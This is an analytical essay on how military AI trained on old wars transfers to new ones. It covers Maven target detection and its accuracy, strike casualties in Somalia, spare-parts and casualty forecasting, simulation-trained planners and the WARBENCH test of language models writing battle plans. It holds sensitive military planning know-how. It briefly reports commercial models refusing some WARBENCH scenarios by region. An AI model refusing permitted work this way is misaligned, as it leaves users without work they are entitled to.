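A detector can identify an object correctly without establishing whose it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from October 2019. While American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

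According to Barakat, the software had correctly recognised a vehicle, but farmworkers and insurgents both use vehicles. The decision that this one was hostile depended on its location and on how the people in the operation interpreted its movements.

Between regular armies the same ambiguity applies to tanks. Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet designs such as the T-72, and each has captured vehicles from the other. Bayes's rule shows how much a recognised type is worth:

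odds(enemy | type, place) = odds(enemy | place) × P(type | enemy) / P(type | friendly).

Sorting tanks into finer categories helps identify their side only where the two armies' equipment differs. If three in four tanks on a stretch of road are Russian, the odds that any one of them is Russian are 3 to 1. If T-72s make up 40 percent of the tanks on each side, recognising a T-72 leaves those odds unchanged, and a Ukrainian crew that fired at every T-72 on that road would be firing at its own side a quarter of the time, even with perfect recognition. But if a newer type makes up 10 percent of Russian tanks there and, through capture, 0.5 percent of Ukrainian ones, its share is 20 times as large on the Russian side. Recognising that type raises the odds to 60 to 1, so the tank is almost certainly Russian.

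Counterinsurgency footage is a poor guide for telling friendly tanks from enemy ones. Nearly every tank filmed over Afghanistan after 2001 belonged to the coalition or the Afghan army, so a model that learned this pattern would tend to label any tank friendly. Islamic State is a partial exception, since it captured tanks and Humvees from the Iraqi army, and pilots over Iraq had to work out who was driving them.

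Armies tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones using other information, including painted markings, radio identification and, above all, the reported positions of their own units. Maven Smart System puts friendly positions on the same map as the detections. This works as long as units can report where they are, but jamming can leave those positions hours out of date. In a war between the United States and China, identification would be less of a problem on land, because the two sides build different tanks. It would be more of a problem at sea, because Chinese forces practise with civilian car ferries, and a ferry with tanks below deck looks like any other ferry.

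### What the published accuracy figures can show

Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that the software did worse outside the desert. Military Times repeated the 60 percent figure in March 2026 and attributed it to Defense Department data, but it probably comes from the 2024 report. Vision models have improved since then, so the comparison is out of date.

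Manson's book reports worse results for the first generation of models. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites its report that detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Manson told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, and that scores in Ukraine dropped to between 10 and 30 percent until the vendors retrained the models.

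| Setting | Reported accuracy | Change from the early footage |
|---|---|---|
| First special operations units | About 50% | Probably little |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Green background, different objects |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | Snow, tanks, wrecks |
| General figure published in 2024 | About 60% | Mixed; lower away from desert |

These numbers support the claim that recognition models can fail badly on unfamiliar data, but they do not show that high-intensity conflict causes the failure. The Philippines was not at war with another state, so a change in landscape and everyday objects can evidently be enough to cause it. An American force tracking insurgents through Philippine jungle would have had the same trouble. In Ukraine, the models encountered snow and tanks together, and a single accuracy score cannot show how much each contributed. If accuracy fell from 60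 to 20 percent, snow might account for 35 of those 40 points or for five.

Separating the effect of landscape from that of vehicle type would take four tests: civilian vehicles in the desert, civilian vehicles in snow, tanks in the desert and tanks in snow. The figures above come mostly from the first and last combinations. The other two are easy to film, because the US Army trains with tanks in the Californian desert and anyone can fly a drone over lorries in Alaska in January. If the model recognised tanks well in the desert but failed to recognise lorries in snow, the commander's problem would be the landscape, and footage from an irregular war in a cold country would help.

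As with Raven Sentry, it is also unclear what the tests counted as "accuracy". The figure of around 50 percent seems to be the share of detections that were correct, while the 2024 figure compares how often software and people identified objects correctly. Manson says that for a long time the team had no measurement of human performance, so the 84 percent is useful, though vague.

Software that scores lower than analysts can still be useful because it can examine more imagery. If an area contains 1,000 tanks and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the imagery, they would find about 84 tanks at 84 percent accuracy. A model that examines all of it and finds 60 percent would find 600. Maven's team made a similar argument, that the algorithms should search areas too large for people and pass what they find to an analyst for checking. This works if the analysts can keep up. According to CSIS,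 an unnamed NGA official told Manson that large language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Speeding up a process that is right 60 percent of the time also produces errors faster, and a staff of the same size has less time to catch each one.

### Early results in Somalia

If the argument about distribution shift is right, Maven should have done well in the places its data came from. Somalia is a useful test because, according to Shabibi, the models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. In December 2017, Maven arrived at Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed.

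Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before that date and the two years after. The counts in Bot Mutiny come from Airwars' long-running record of strikes there.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | about 1.5 |

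Most of the threefold rise in deaths thus came from the larger number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose by only about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153. But with numbers this small, if the underlying risk had not changed, a gap of that size would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

The comparison has no control group, and several other things changed in 2017. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes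 and the risk of each. Shabibi acknowledges other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

Maven was disconnected early on, and if operators left it off for part of the second period, some of the 153 strikes had nothing to do with it. The study therefore cannot show that Maven increased civilian deaths. It does count against the claim that AI visibly made American targeting safer, since the totals show no sign of improvement. Deaths might still have been higher without the software. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. His claim is no easier to check than the claim that Maven increased civilian deaths in Somalia.

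Bot Mutiny quotes a Palantir spokesperson's reply to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, which published the study jointly. In the quoted reply, the spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but did not dispute the counts. Bot Mutiny includes no response from the Pentagon.

The operators' experience is better evidence about the training data than the casualty figures are. A detector that is wrong more than half the time in a country that supplied its training footage already has a high R_old, from problems that a new war did not cause. If a model errs on 50 percent of cases there and 80 percent in Ukraine, the shift accounts for 30 points, and the other 50 would be present in any war. Haste may be part of the explanation, since the team fielded its first models about six months after receiving its money. Somalia also attracted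 experiments that might not have been welcome elsewhere. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the higher-profile wars.

### Adapting a trained model

Engineers can address much of this by adapting an existing image-recognition network instead of training a new one for each war. These networks work in layers. The early layers respond to edges, corners and textures, which occur in every photograph, and later layers combine them into wheels, roofs or hulls. Developers can keep the early layers, replace the last one and train on a small set of new pictures, which is called transfer learning. One widely used network has about 25 million adjustable numbers and passes 2,048 features to its final layer. Adding five new categories, such as tank, launcher, radar, warship and wreck, requires only about 10,000 new numbers (5 × 2,048). Fitting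 those takes far fewer images than fitting the whole network.

Maven grew out of this idea. The Pentagon group that proposed it had looked at commercial vision software, including software for self-driving cars, and wanted to apply it to drone video. According to Kraus, a colleague of Colonel Cukor paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage for the first demonstration. If features learned from commercial photographs could help a model analyse Reaper video, those learned from Reaper video should also help it recognise tanks.

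The war in Ukraine tested the idea in practice. After the detection scores collapsed, the Americans moved satellites to photograph the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and sent the images to the vendors for retraining. The scores began to recover. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help. On its busiest day it passed 267.

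This is the strongest evidence for adapting old models, and strong evidence against the view that counterinsurgency footage had made them useless for any other war. But it was an emergency repair with no control, such as a model trained from scratch on the same Ukrainian images. In the interview, Manson didn't give a final score or say how many new images there were. The number of targets passed doesn't measure accuracy either, because analysts had other sources and could discard bad detections.

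The new images may also have been unusually easy to get. When an armoured column is stuck on a main road, its vehicles are in the open, close together and in a known place. A model trained on those images learns what uncovered Russian tanks look like from above, but might miss the same tanks under nets in a wood a month later. A fair test would train the model on images of the column and score it on vehicles that crews in another sector had tried to hide.

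Three months was acceptable for the United States, which was not itself fighting. In a war over Taiwan, the most important targets might appear in the first days. Manson calls it "mission-critical" to have algorithms that already suit the landscape and the enemy's weapons when the fighting starts.

Whether a modest amount of new data is enough depends on the accuracy a commander needs. Error rates in image recognition often fall roughly as a power of the number of labelled examples. If we assume an exponent of 0.3, halving the error takes about ten times as many images. A retrained model that is wrong 40 percent of the time after 1,000 images would then need about 10,000 to reach 20 percent and 100,000 to reach 10 percent. Retraining on images of snow can also make a model less accurate in the desert unless developers mix in some of the old images, which is one reason to keep the old archive.

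Experience with ships fits this pattern. In 2023, well before any war, the United States began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms on them. The team eventually showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson reports that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the models run on boats with a single camera, where a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. A second lens might solve this problem, which more training images will not fix.

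Ships are also among the easier military objects to photograph in peacetime, because they have to leave port and satellites can follow them. An army can keep its mobile launchers in sheds and tunnels until it needs them. Parade footage is plentiful, but it shows the launchers clean, uncovered and on tarmac.

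## Supply, casualty and planning models

A brigade that has found its targets still needs shells, spare parts and hospital beds. Staffs estimate these needs from what earlier operations used, so old data can mislead them even if every targeting model works.

### Spare parts for the A-10C

A US Air Force squadron deploys with a readiness spares package, a kit of parts meant to keep its aircraft flying for 30 days without resupply. A missing part can ground an aircraft, and a surplus one wastes money. In a RAND study, Zhang and colleagues examined whether machine learning could predict part failures better. They tested this on the A-10C, a ground-attack aircraft that flew for years over Iraq and Afghanistan.

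The Air Force relies on the Aircraft Sustainability Model, which the Logistics Management Institute created in the 1970s. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Aerospace & Defense Technology's summary of the study, explains that the model first predicts how many of each part will fail at a base within 30 days. This prediction assumes that failures follow a Poisson distribution, like the vehicle movements at the compound in the earlier example. The table applies this step to one invented part. The model then compares the predicted failures with the stock on hand, estimates how many aircraft the shortages would ground, and lists the purchases that would do most to keep aircraft available.

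| Average failures in 30 days | Spares in the kit | Chance of running out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 10 | 4% |
| 2 or 10, equally likely | 10 | 21% |

Five spares are plenty in peacetime. If war triples the average number of failures to six, the squadron is more likely than not to run out. Doubling the kit to ten solves this, but only if planners know the new average. In the last row, half of all deployments are quiet and half are very busy. The average is still six, but ten spares run out about five times as often as they would without that variation.

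Zhang and colleagues compared the existing model with historical records and found that it predicted failures of many parts poorly. Their machine-learning model did better and was "much more cost effective" as a result, though they don't quantify the gain in their summary. Once they updated the existing model with data, it came quite close to the machine-learning model. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the data, and that an air force could get most of it without machine learning.

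LMI's *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (2020) reports a weaker result. LMI, the current name of the institute behind the original model, tried a wide range of techniques, but sparse demand data limited their success. Even the RAND team had to extract its records by hand through nested menus and then clean them.

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as a reliance on peacetime data, which could apply to any kind of war. Records from Iraq and Afghanistan would narrow the gap a little, because they cover heavy flying in heat and dust, but they include little damage from modern air defences. A missile fragment can wreck a tail fin that would otherwise outlast the aircraft. If a part has not failed in 300 aircraft-months, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about once in 100 aircraft-months of the same kind of flying.

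RAND suggests penalising a model more heavily for predicting too few failures than too many, or having it predict the time until a part fails. The first option builds in a safety margin, but someone still has to decide how large it should be, and the data cannot be used to determine that. Aerospace & Defense Technology notes that planning for war will require additional assumptions and policy choices.

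Regular retraining, RAND's other remedy, would work for common parts, but not in time for the first kit, which leaves before the war has produced any data. If a squadron has six failures of a part in its first month, the standard error is √6 failures, or about 40 percent of the estimated rate. Pooling data from ten squadrons with 60 failures between them would cut that to 13 percent, which is precise enough to fill the second kit if they are all flying in similar conditions. For a part that fails once a month across the whole fleet, reaching the same precision would take five years.

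### Wounds and the time to surgery

Medical planners need to know how many people will be wounded, what wounds they will have and how long they will take to reach a surgeon. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan left detailed records of all three. Explosives caused 74 percent of the casualties in the main US trauma registry, according to a report cited in *Epidemiology of Trauma Patients from the Mosul Offensive, 2016–2017*, and bullets caused most of the rest.

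The table compares some inputs to a casualty model with figures from Ukraine. The categories do not match exactly, so only large differences are informative.

| Input | Iraq and Afghanistan | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Explosives, about three quarters | Blast, often combined with burns and penetrating wounds |
| Part of the body | Muscles and bones, about 50% of wounds | Limbs, about 70% of injuries |
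| Time | 75 minutes on average to reach care in Helmand, 2008–2012 | Tourniquets in place for 50 to 380 minutes, 2014–2022 |
| Safety of hospitals | Mostly on protected bases | 1,503 verified attacks on health care in 18 months |

The broad cause of injury hardly changes in the new war, and *Early Anti-Rhabdomyolysis Infusion Therapy Before Tourniquet Release*, the source of the limb and tourniquet figures, describes the wounds as similar. A model whose only categories were "explosive" and "bullet" would therefore register little change, and would group injuries from a mine under an armoured truck with those from a grenade dropped by a drone. *Drone-Induced Midfacial Blast Injuries*, on casualties linked to the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, describes drone explosives that burn the face and break its bones into many pieces at once. A patient with both injuries may need several kinds of surgeon.

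In Ukraine, doctors also see far more cases in which the lower spine has broken away from the pelvis, formerly a rare injury. *Integrative Rehabilitation for War-Related Polytrauma* attributes the increase partly to more destructive weapons and partly to better control of bleeding, which keeps more of the worst injured alive until surgery. Hospital records can therefore show worse wounds because first aid has improved, and a planner who attributed the change to enemy weapons alone would be wrong.

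Time to care changes much more. Evacuation took an average of around 12.5 hours in the Second World War and 5 hours or more in Korea, and often over 8 hours in the Falklands in 1982, according to *Regenerative medicine and war*. It was faster in Helmand because helicopters could usually fly to the wounded. Volunteer medics interviewed for *A qualitative assessment of Ukraine’s trauma system during the Russian conflict* thought that casualties at the front were unlikely to reach a hospital within the first hour.

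The Ukrainian evidence is mixed. *Management of thoracoabdominal gunshot injuries by using minimally invasive surgery* reports one death (3 percent) in a small series of patients shot in the chest and abdomen and treated at Ukrainian field hospitals. The surgeons think evacuation within an hour helped, but the series includes only patients who survived long enough to reach them. The tourniquet figures cover mostly years before the full-scale invasion of 2022. They are also an imperfect measure of travel time, because a medic may remove a tourniquet on the way.

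The Helmand records don't cover long delays in reaching a surgeon. Suppose that 10 percent of badly wounded people die if they reach a surgeon after one hour, and 13 percent if it takes two. A planner could extend the trend by adding 3 percentage points for each further hour, or by multiplying the odds of death by about 1.34 each hour. Both methods fit these two figures exactly. For an eight-hour journey, the first predicts that 31 percent will die and the second 47 percent, a difference of about 160 deaths per 1,000 casualties. Records from Korea or the Falklands cover such delays, but medicine has changed since then.

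The effect of delay also depends on the wound. In *Impact of prehospital medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) transport time on combat mortality*, shorter transport times were associated with better survival among patients who had both an amputation and internal torso injuries, but made no measurable difference among those with only an amputated arm or leg. A single average curve would therefore be wrong for a war with a different mix of wounds, even if it covered the right range of times.

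Delay also multiplies the need for medics and vehicles. The average number of wounded people in transit equals the number wounded per hour times the hours each journey takes. With 12 casualties a day and journeys of 75 minutes, fewer than one person is in transit on average, compared with 80 people when there are 240 casualties a day and journeys take eight hours. The force then has 20 times as many casualties but needs 128 times as many places in ambulances and aid posts, because each journey also takes longer.

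Some of those aid posts will come under attack. In *Typology and implications of verified attacks on health care in Ukraine*, Kim, Bruni and colleagues (2024) found that 83 percent of the attacks over 18 months involved heavy weapons and 37 percent occurred in the first six weeks. That is about 13 attacks a day in the first six weeks and fewer than two a day afterwards. A planner who used the 18-month average would underestimate the initial rate of attacks nearly fivefold.

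Like incident reports, medical records depend on who was there to write them. France opened a military hospital at Kabul airport in July 2009. From 2010, fewer French casualties appeared in the American registry, although French deaths in Afghanistan rose. *Description of trauma among French service members* suggests that the French hospital was treating most of the French casualties. A model trained on the registry would have shown the risk to French soldiers falling.

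### Ammunition

Forecasting ammunition use has a further difficulty, which is that an army's own software can raise it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven Smart System, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If targets arrive faster, guns will run out of shells sooner. They therefore propose extending the system to ammunition resupply, which now takes four steps:

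1. The staff forecasts needs from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation.
2. Artillery units report what they have, what they have fired and what they expect to need over the next 72 hours.
3. The staff checks the reports by hand and writes an order.
4. Logistics officers plan the deliveries.

The unit reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners keep much of the information in their own spreadsheets. The proposed tool would gather this information in one place and keep a draft order up to date. Most of this is bookkeeping, which works the same way in any war. Better bookkeeping could well help an artillery brigade more than a better forecast would.

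The forecast in the first step depends on the enemy. If a staff plans to attack 40 targets a day with 10 rounds each, it needs 400 rounds. If a share *f* of attacks fails and has to be repeated, the total becomes 400/(1 − *f*). This is 444 rounds when one attack in ten fails and 800 when half do. A failure rate estimated from attacks on insurgents without decoys or quick-moving launchers would probably be too low for a peer war. The records from Iraq and Afghanistan also contain few periods in which an army fired thousands of shells a day for months, so they provide little data for modeling consumption at that level.

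For deliveries, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want planning tools like those of FedEx, UPS and Amazon, with a live map that includes threats to the route. Parcel companies rarely have to plan for heavy losses of lorries. If a tenth of the lorries were lost on each leg of a three-leg route, about 73 percent of the shells would arrive, and the depot would have to send about 1,370 to deliver 1,000. An algorithm can easily account for such losses if it has a loss rate, but roadside bombs in Iraq are a poor basis for estimating losses to missiles and drones. The tool does not exist yet, so nobody has measured how large its errors would be.

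### Planners trained in simulation

Some planning software needs little data from past wars. American air planners follow a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War, and spend much of it matching aircraft, crews, weapons and refuelling tankers to a list of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider this matching a scheduling problem that computers could solve in minutes. They would leave the choice of weapons and tactics to experienced people.

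Choosing a good plan against an enemy who reacts is harder, and no record exists of the war being planned for, so developers often train a model in a simulated war. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many actions and receives a score for each result, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely.

Scholl, Zhang and colleagues tested this in another volume of the RAND series, published in 2024, by training a model to plan aircraft routes through enemy air defences. The model typically did worse than standard optimisation, which searches for the best route through a fixed set of threats. But when a new threat appeared, which can make an optimised route wrong, the model could respond in seconds. The researchers recommend using the model for the first reaction, giving people time to work out a better plan.

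Both methods depend on what the simulation assumes about the enemy. If it assumes that enemy missiles reach 100 kilometres when they actually reach 130, a route that stays 110 kilometres from the launchers will appear safe but be within range. A planner using optimisation can enter the correct range and rerun the program. A trained model may need retraining, unless its developers made missile range one of its inputs.

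An assumption about behaviour is harder to correct. Suppose the simulated enemy attacks along the coast nine times in ten and inland otherwise. Plan A wins 80 percent of the time against a coastal attack and 20 percent against an inland one, while plan B wins 60 percent of the time against either. If *p* is the chance of a coastal attack, plan A is better when

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) > 0.6,

that is, when *p* is above two thirds. A model trained in this simulation would choose plan A and expect to win 74 percent of the time. If the real enemy attacks along the coast only three times in ten, plan A wins 38 percent of the time. An enemy who learned of the choice would always attack inland, and plan A would win only one time in five.

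Simpson and colleagues make this argument about all synthetic data, including handwritten examples, altered copies of real records and simulation output. A military's beliefs about how its enemy will fight become "cemented in the data". A more detailed simulation does not necessarily help, because it is hard to validate and may prepare the software for only a narrow set of situations. Simpson and colleagues also doubt that fast retraining would solve this, since developers could keep updating a model that was wrong from the start.

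The best reply is to vary the assumptions by training a model against thousands of simulated enemies with different missile ranges, habits and levels of skill, so that it does not rely on any one of them. In the example above, a model trained with inland attacks in half its simulations would choose plan B. This works well for uncertain quantities, such as a missile's range, but it cannot prepare the model for a tactic that nobody thought to include. Human staffs can miss such tactics too, and building a simulation at least forces them to write down their assumptions so that others can question them.

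Simulation is also more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. Physics limits how a missile flies, and engineers can check a simulated flight against a test launch, but they have no such check for a prediction that a government will surrender after losing a port. Simpson and colleagues would therefore consider full automation for defence against a salvo of hypersonic missiles, where a late response is as bad as a wrong one, but would want much more context and human judgement before approving a hypersonic attack.

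In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design for South Korea that would automate planning from the study of terrain to the choice of a plan. They warn that the plans depend heavily on what staffs expect the enemy to do, and that a wrong prediction can make the whole manoeuvre fail. They also note that little technical detail or testing of such systems is public. This makes it hard to say how often the problem that worries Simpson and colleagues occurs in practice.

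### Language models and WARBENCH

Large language models learn mainly from books, articles and websites, which contain far more about Napoleon, the world wars and Cold War doctrine than about raids in Helmand. If training data determines where a model does well, these models should do better on wars between major powers than on counterinsurgency, the opposite of a model trained on drone video. This bias matters because armed forces have begun to use language models. According to Park and colleagues, analysts already work with Anthropic's Claude inside Maven Smart System.

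*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. The team removed the names of countries, places and weapons and discarded scenarios that a model seemed to have memorised. For large wars, they chose one local engagement, such as the Handan campaign of 1945 in the Chinese civil war. Each model acted as commander and wrote a plan. A plan could earn up to 3 points for choosing the right targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting its own troops. Three language models graded the plans, and the team converted the average score to a scale from 0 to 1.

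The table averages the scores within three groups of models: commercial ones (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), large open ones, and small ones that run on a laptop.

| Type of conflict | Scenarios | Commercial | Large open | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between states | 19 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Civil war | 55 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Insurgency | 50 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Hybrid, below open war | 12 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

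All nine models did better on wars between states than on insurgencies, the opposite of the expected bias. Li and colleagues think this is probably because training text covers many well-documented wars between states and includes much formal doctrine. They did not test this explanation, for example by training a model on different text.

The balance of forces could explain the gap just as well. Claude scored 0.95 when the sides were nearly equal, 0.88 when one was two to three times as strong, and 0.76 when the difference was larger. If 14 of the 19 wars between states were nearly equal and the other five moderately unequal, the balance of forces alone would give them an average score of 0.93. If 29 of the 50 insurgencies were very unequal and the rest moderately so, it would give them an average of 0.81. Both averages match Claude's actual scores. Terrain may also contribute, since the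 models did best in open country and worst in cities.

Insurgency may simply be harder to plan for. Only language models took the test, so it is unclear whether human officers would show the same gap. The scoring may also favour conventional war, because choosing targets and allocating forces are easier to grade when the enemy has tanks than when he lives among civilians.

Another weakness is that all three graders were among the nine models under test, so each helped to grade its own plans. Li and colleagues found that automated graders following expert checklists agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time across 27 scenarios. But that comparison concerned breaches of the laws of war, so it doesn't show that models can judge operational decisions such as when to commit the reserves.

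For a war against a peer, WARBENCH's results on missing and false information matter more than its results by type of conflict. The scores in the table come from complete and consistent descriptions, which a staff under jamming would not have. When Li and colleagues removed 40 percent of the sentences, Claude's average fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and at 60 percent it fell to 0.52. False reports, which a capable enemy would try to plant, lowered the score more. When apparently credible sources contradicted 40 percent of the facts, Claude scored 0.48, and the models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction.

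A headquarters that loses its satellite link also loses any model that runs in a distant data centre. If it falls back on a small model running on a laptop, the average score for wars between states drops from 0.89 to 0.34, a far larger difference than the gap between types of conflict. Compressing the small models to make them faster lowered their scores further. A headquarters could avoid much of this loss by carrying a server powerful enough to run a large open model, but it would have to move and power the server. The scores date from early 2026, and newer models of every size may do better.

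Commercial models can also refuse to answer. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios. All three commercial models refused those linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union. An army would want to check its planning tool for such regional refusals before a war.

Written scenarios are a reasonable way to find such faults. They can show whether a model gets doctrine right, identifies a protected hospital or misses a contradiction between two reports, and researchers can repeat the test with one detail changed. They are much weaker evidence that a plan would work, because no enemy responds to it, no convoy arrives late, and the grade depends on a checklist instead of the outcome of a battle. The scenario's writer has also already chosen the facts, which a real staff would have to find among thousands of reports, many of them late or wrong.

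## Whether data from Ukraine and Iran fills the gap

The newest combat data now comes from Ukraine and Iran. Drone crews in Ukraine have filmed more than four years of war between two regular armies, and the United States has been at war with Iran, a state with air defences, missiles and a navy, since February 28, 2026. If developers can train their models on data from these wars, the shortcomings of older footage from Iraq and Afghanistan may hardly matter. Whether the new data fills the gap depends on what it contains, who may use it, and how closely these wars resemble one around Taiwan.

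### What Ukraine shares and what a company sells

In early March 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence offered to let foreign partners train models on its combat data. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, Ukraine has millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and the ministry believes no other country has made such an offer. A company gets controlled access to the data relevant to its project, while the government keeps control of the full database. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, presented the offer as a trade in which partners get real data and Ukraine gets better autonomous systems sooner.

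The images and videos show vehicles, drones, infantry and other targets, with labels detailed enough for narrow tasks. In January the Ukrainian defence-technology cluster Brave1 had also opened a "Dataroom" of visual and thermal images, meant mainly for models that detect and intercept aerial threats. Ukraine's own forces use such data too. Their battlefield information network, Delta, now detects enemy equipment automatically, and the ministry says this helps target more than 2,000 Russian assets a day. That figure comes from the government that runs the system, and it counts targets rather than correct detections.

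Developers can also buy footage from Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling firm in Virginia. In June 2026 it added more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to its library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*. The labels cover airborne objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. The footage is available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and the NATO countries. Peter Kant, the firm's chief executive, did not disclose where the footage came from or which defence agencies are customers.

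Half a million hours is less than the estimated 700,000 hours that US Central Command collected in 2017 alone, but Kant describes all of it as labelled, which was never true of the American archive. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours of video contains 54 billion frames. One person labelling a frame every second for 2,000 hours a year would need 7,500 years to finish. The firm must therefore have labelled only a sample of the frames or used software to label most of them, and a buyer would want to know how many labels a person has checked.

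Neighbouring frames also repeat each other. If *n* images come in clips of *m* frames, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same clip, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent images. With ρ = 0.9, 100,000 images in clips of 100 frames are worth about 1,100. Small drones have an advantage here, since short flights by thousands of crews produce more varied pictures than one Reaper circling a compound.

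Kant told DefenseScoop that the footage has "every weather condition, every terrain type". Ukraine has steppe, forest, ruined towns and deep snow, but no jungle or open ocean. His claim that real footage contains situations a simulation would not is more plausible. However, he is selling the product, and his firm also holds the large labelling contract that supports Maven, so it has plenty of experience with this work but is hardly a neutral judge of it. Neither he nor the Ukrainian ministry cites an independent test of a model trained on their data. The origin of the footage is secret, so an outside buyer may not be able to tell which sectors, seasons and types of drone it covers.

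Even excellent data from this war goes out of date before the war ends. Russian crews fit cages and improvised armour to their tanks, and CEPA warns that a model trained on older images may not recognise the result. Suppose crews modify 5 percent of the remaining plain tanks each month, and a model detects 90 percent of plain tanks but only 40 percent of modified ones. After a year, 46 percent of the tanks are modified and the model detects 67 percent of all tanks. After two years it detects 55 percent. Ukraine can keep adding new pictures, so continuing access to its database would be more useful than a static copy of the same size.

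### Ukraine and a war in the western Pacific

The table compares the war in Ukraine with one possible Pacific war, in which China attacks Taiwan and the United States intervenes.

| Feature | Ukraine | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Farmland, woods and towns, with some fighting in the Black Sea | Sea and air at first; cities and forested mountains if Chinese troops land |
| Distances | Small drones work mostly within a few tens of kilometres of the front | The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest; Guam is some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan |
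| Drones | Huge numbers of small, cheap ones, plus long-range attack drones | Long-range aircraft and sea drones; small ones chiefly after a landing |
| Air power | Air defences keep most crewed aircraft away from the enemy's side of the front | Large fleets of modern fighters on both sides, some flying from carriers |
| Equipment | Soviet and Russian designs, and Western donations | Chinese designs, some of them bought from Russia or derived from Russian ones |
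| Length | More than four years, enough to retrain a model many times | Unknown; the decisive fighting could come in the first days |

The Ukrainian collection may not cover the targets that matter in a different war. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, says a company that wants to intercept Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia fires at Ukraine, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and has no use for pictures of tanks or trenches. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to find Chinese landing ships needs pictures of those ships. Prylypko calls the collection "essentially a universal military dataset", according to CEPA, but his example suggests otherwise.

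Shaheds are also the best case for transfer between wars, because a Shahed over Kuwait is much the same machine as one over Kyiv. Iran has used such drones against American bases and Gulf states, and Ukraine has sent more than 200 service personnel to the Middle East to help defend against Iranian air attacks. Elena Davlikanova concludes in the CEPA article that nothing can replace battlefield experience. The deployment shows that Ukraine's partners value that experience, though it is stronger evidence about the people than about any model. The case for transfer is weaker for a Chinese cruise missile, which is a different machine from a Shahed.

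Several other things in the Ukrainian data should carry over to the Pacific. Jamming degrades video in similar ways everywhere, so a model that has learned to handle frozen or noisy frames from Ukraine should be able to use that skill in the Pacific. China bought S-300 and S-400 air-defence systems from Russia, so images and radar signals of those systems collected in Ukraine should help a model recognise the Chinese ones, provided their crews have not altered them much. If Chinese troops landed on Taiwan and fought their way inland, small-drone footage of armoured vehicles would become far more relevant than in the first week of the war.

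Much less of the data applies to fighting at sea. An hour after a sighting, a destroyer at 30 knots can be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres, and a battery-powered drone with a range of 20 kilometres could search only a small part of it. The Black Sea is a partial exception. Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with missiles in April 2022 and later drove much of the fleet away from Crimea with missiles and sea drones. Those attacks produced data on warships under fire, but only from a handful of ships in an enclosed sea with no aircraft carriers.

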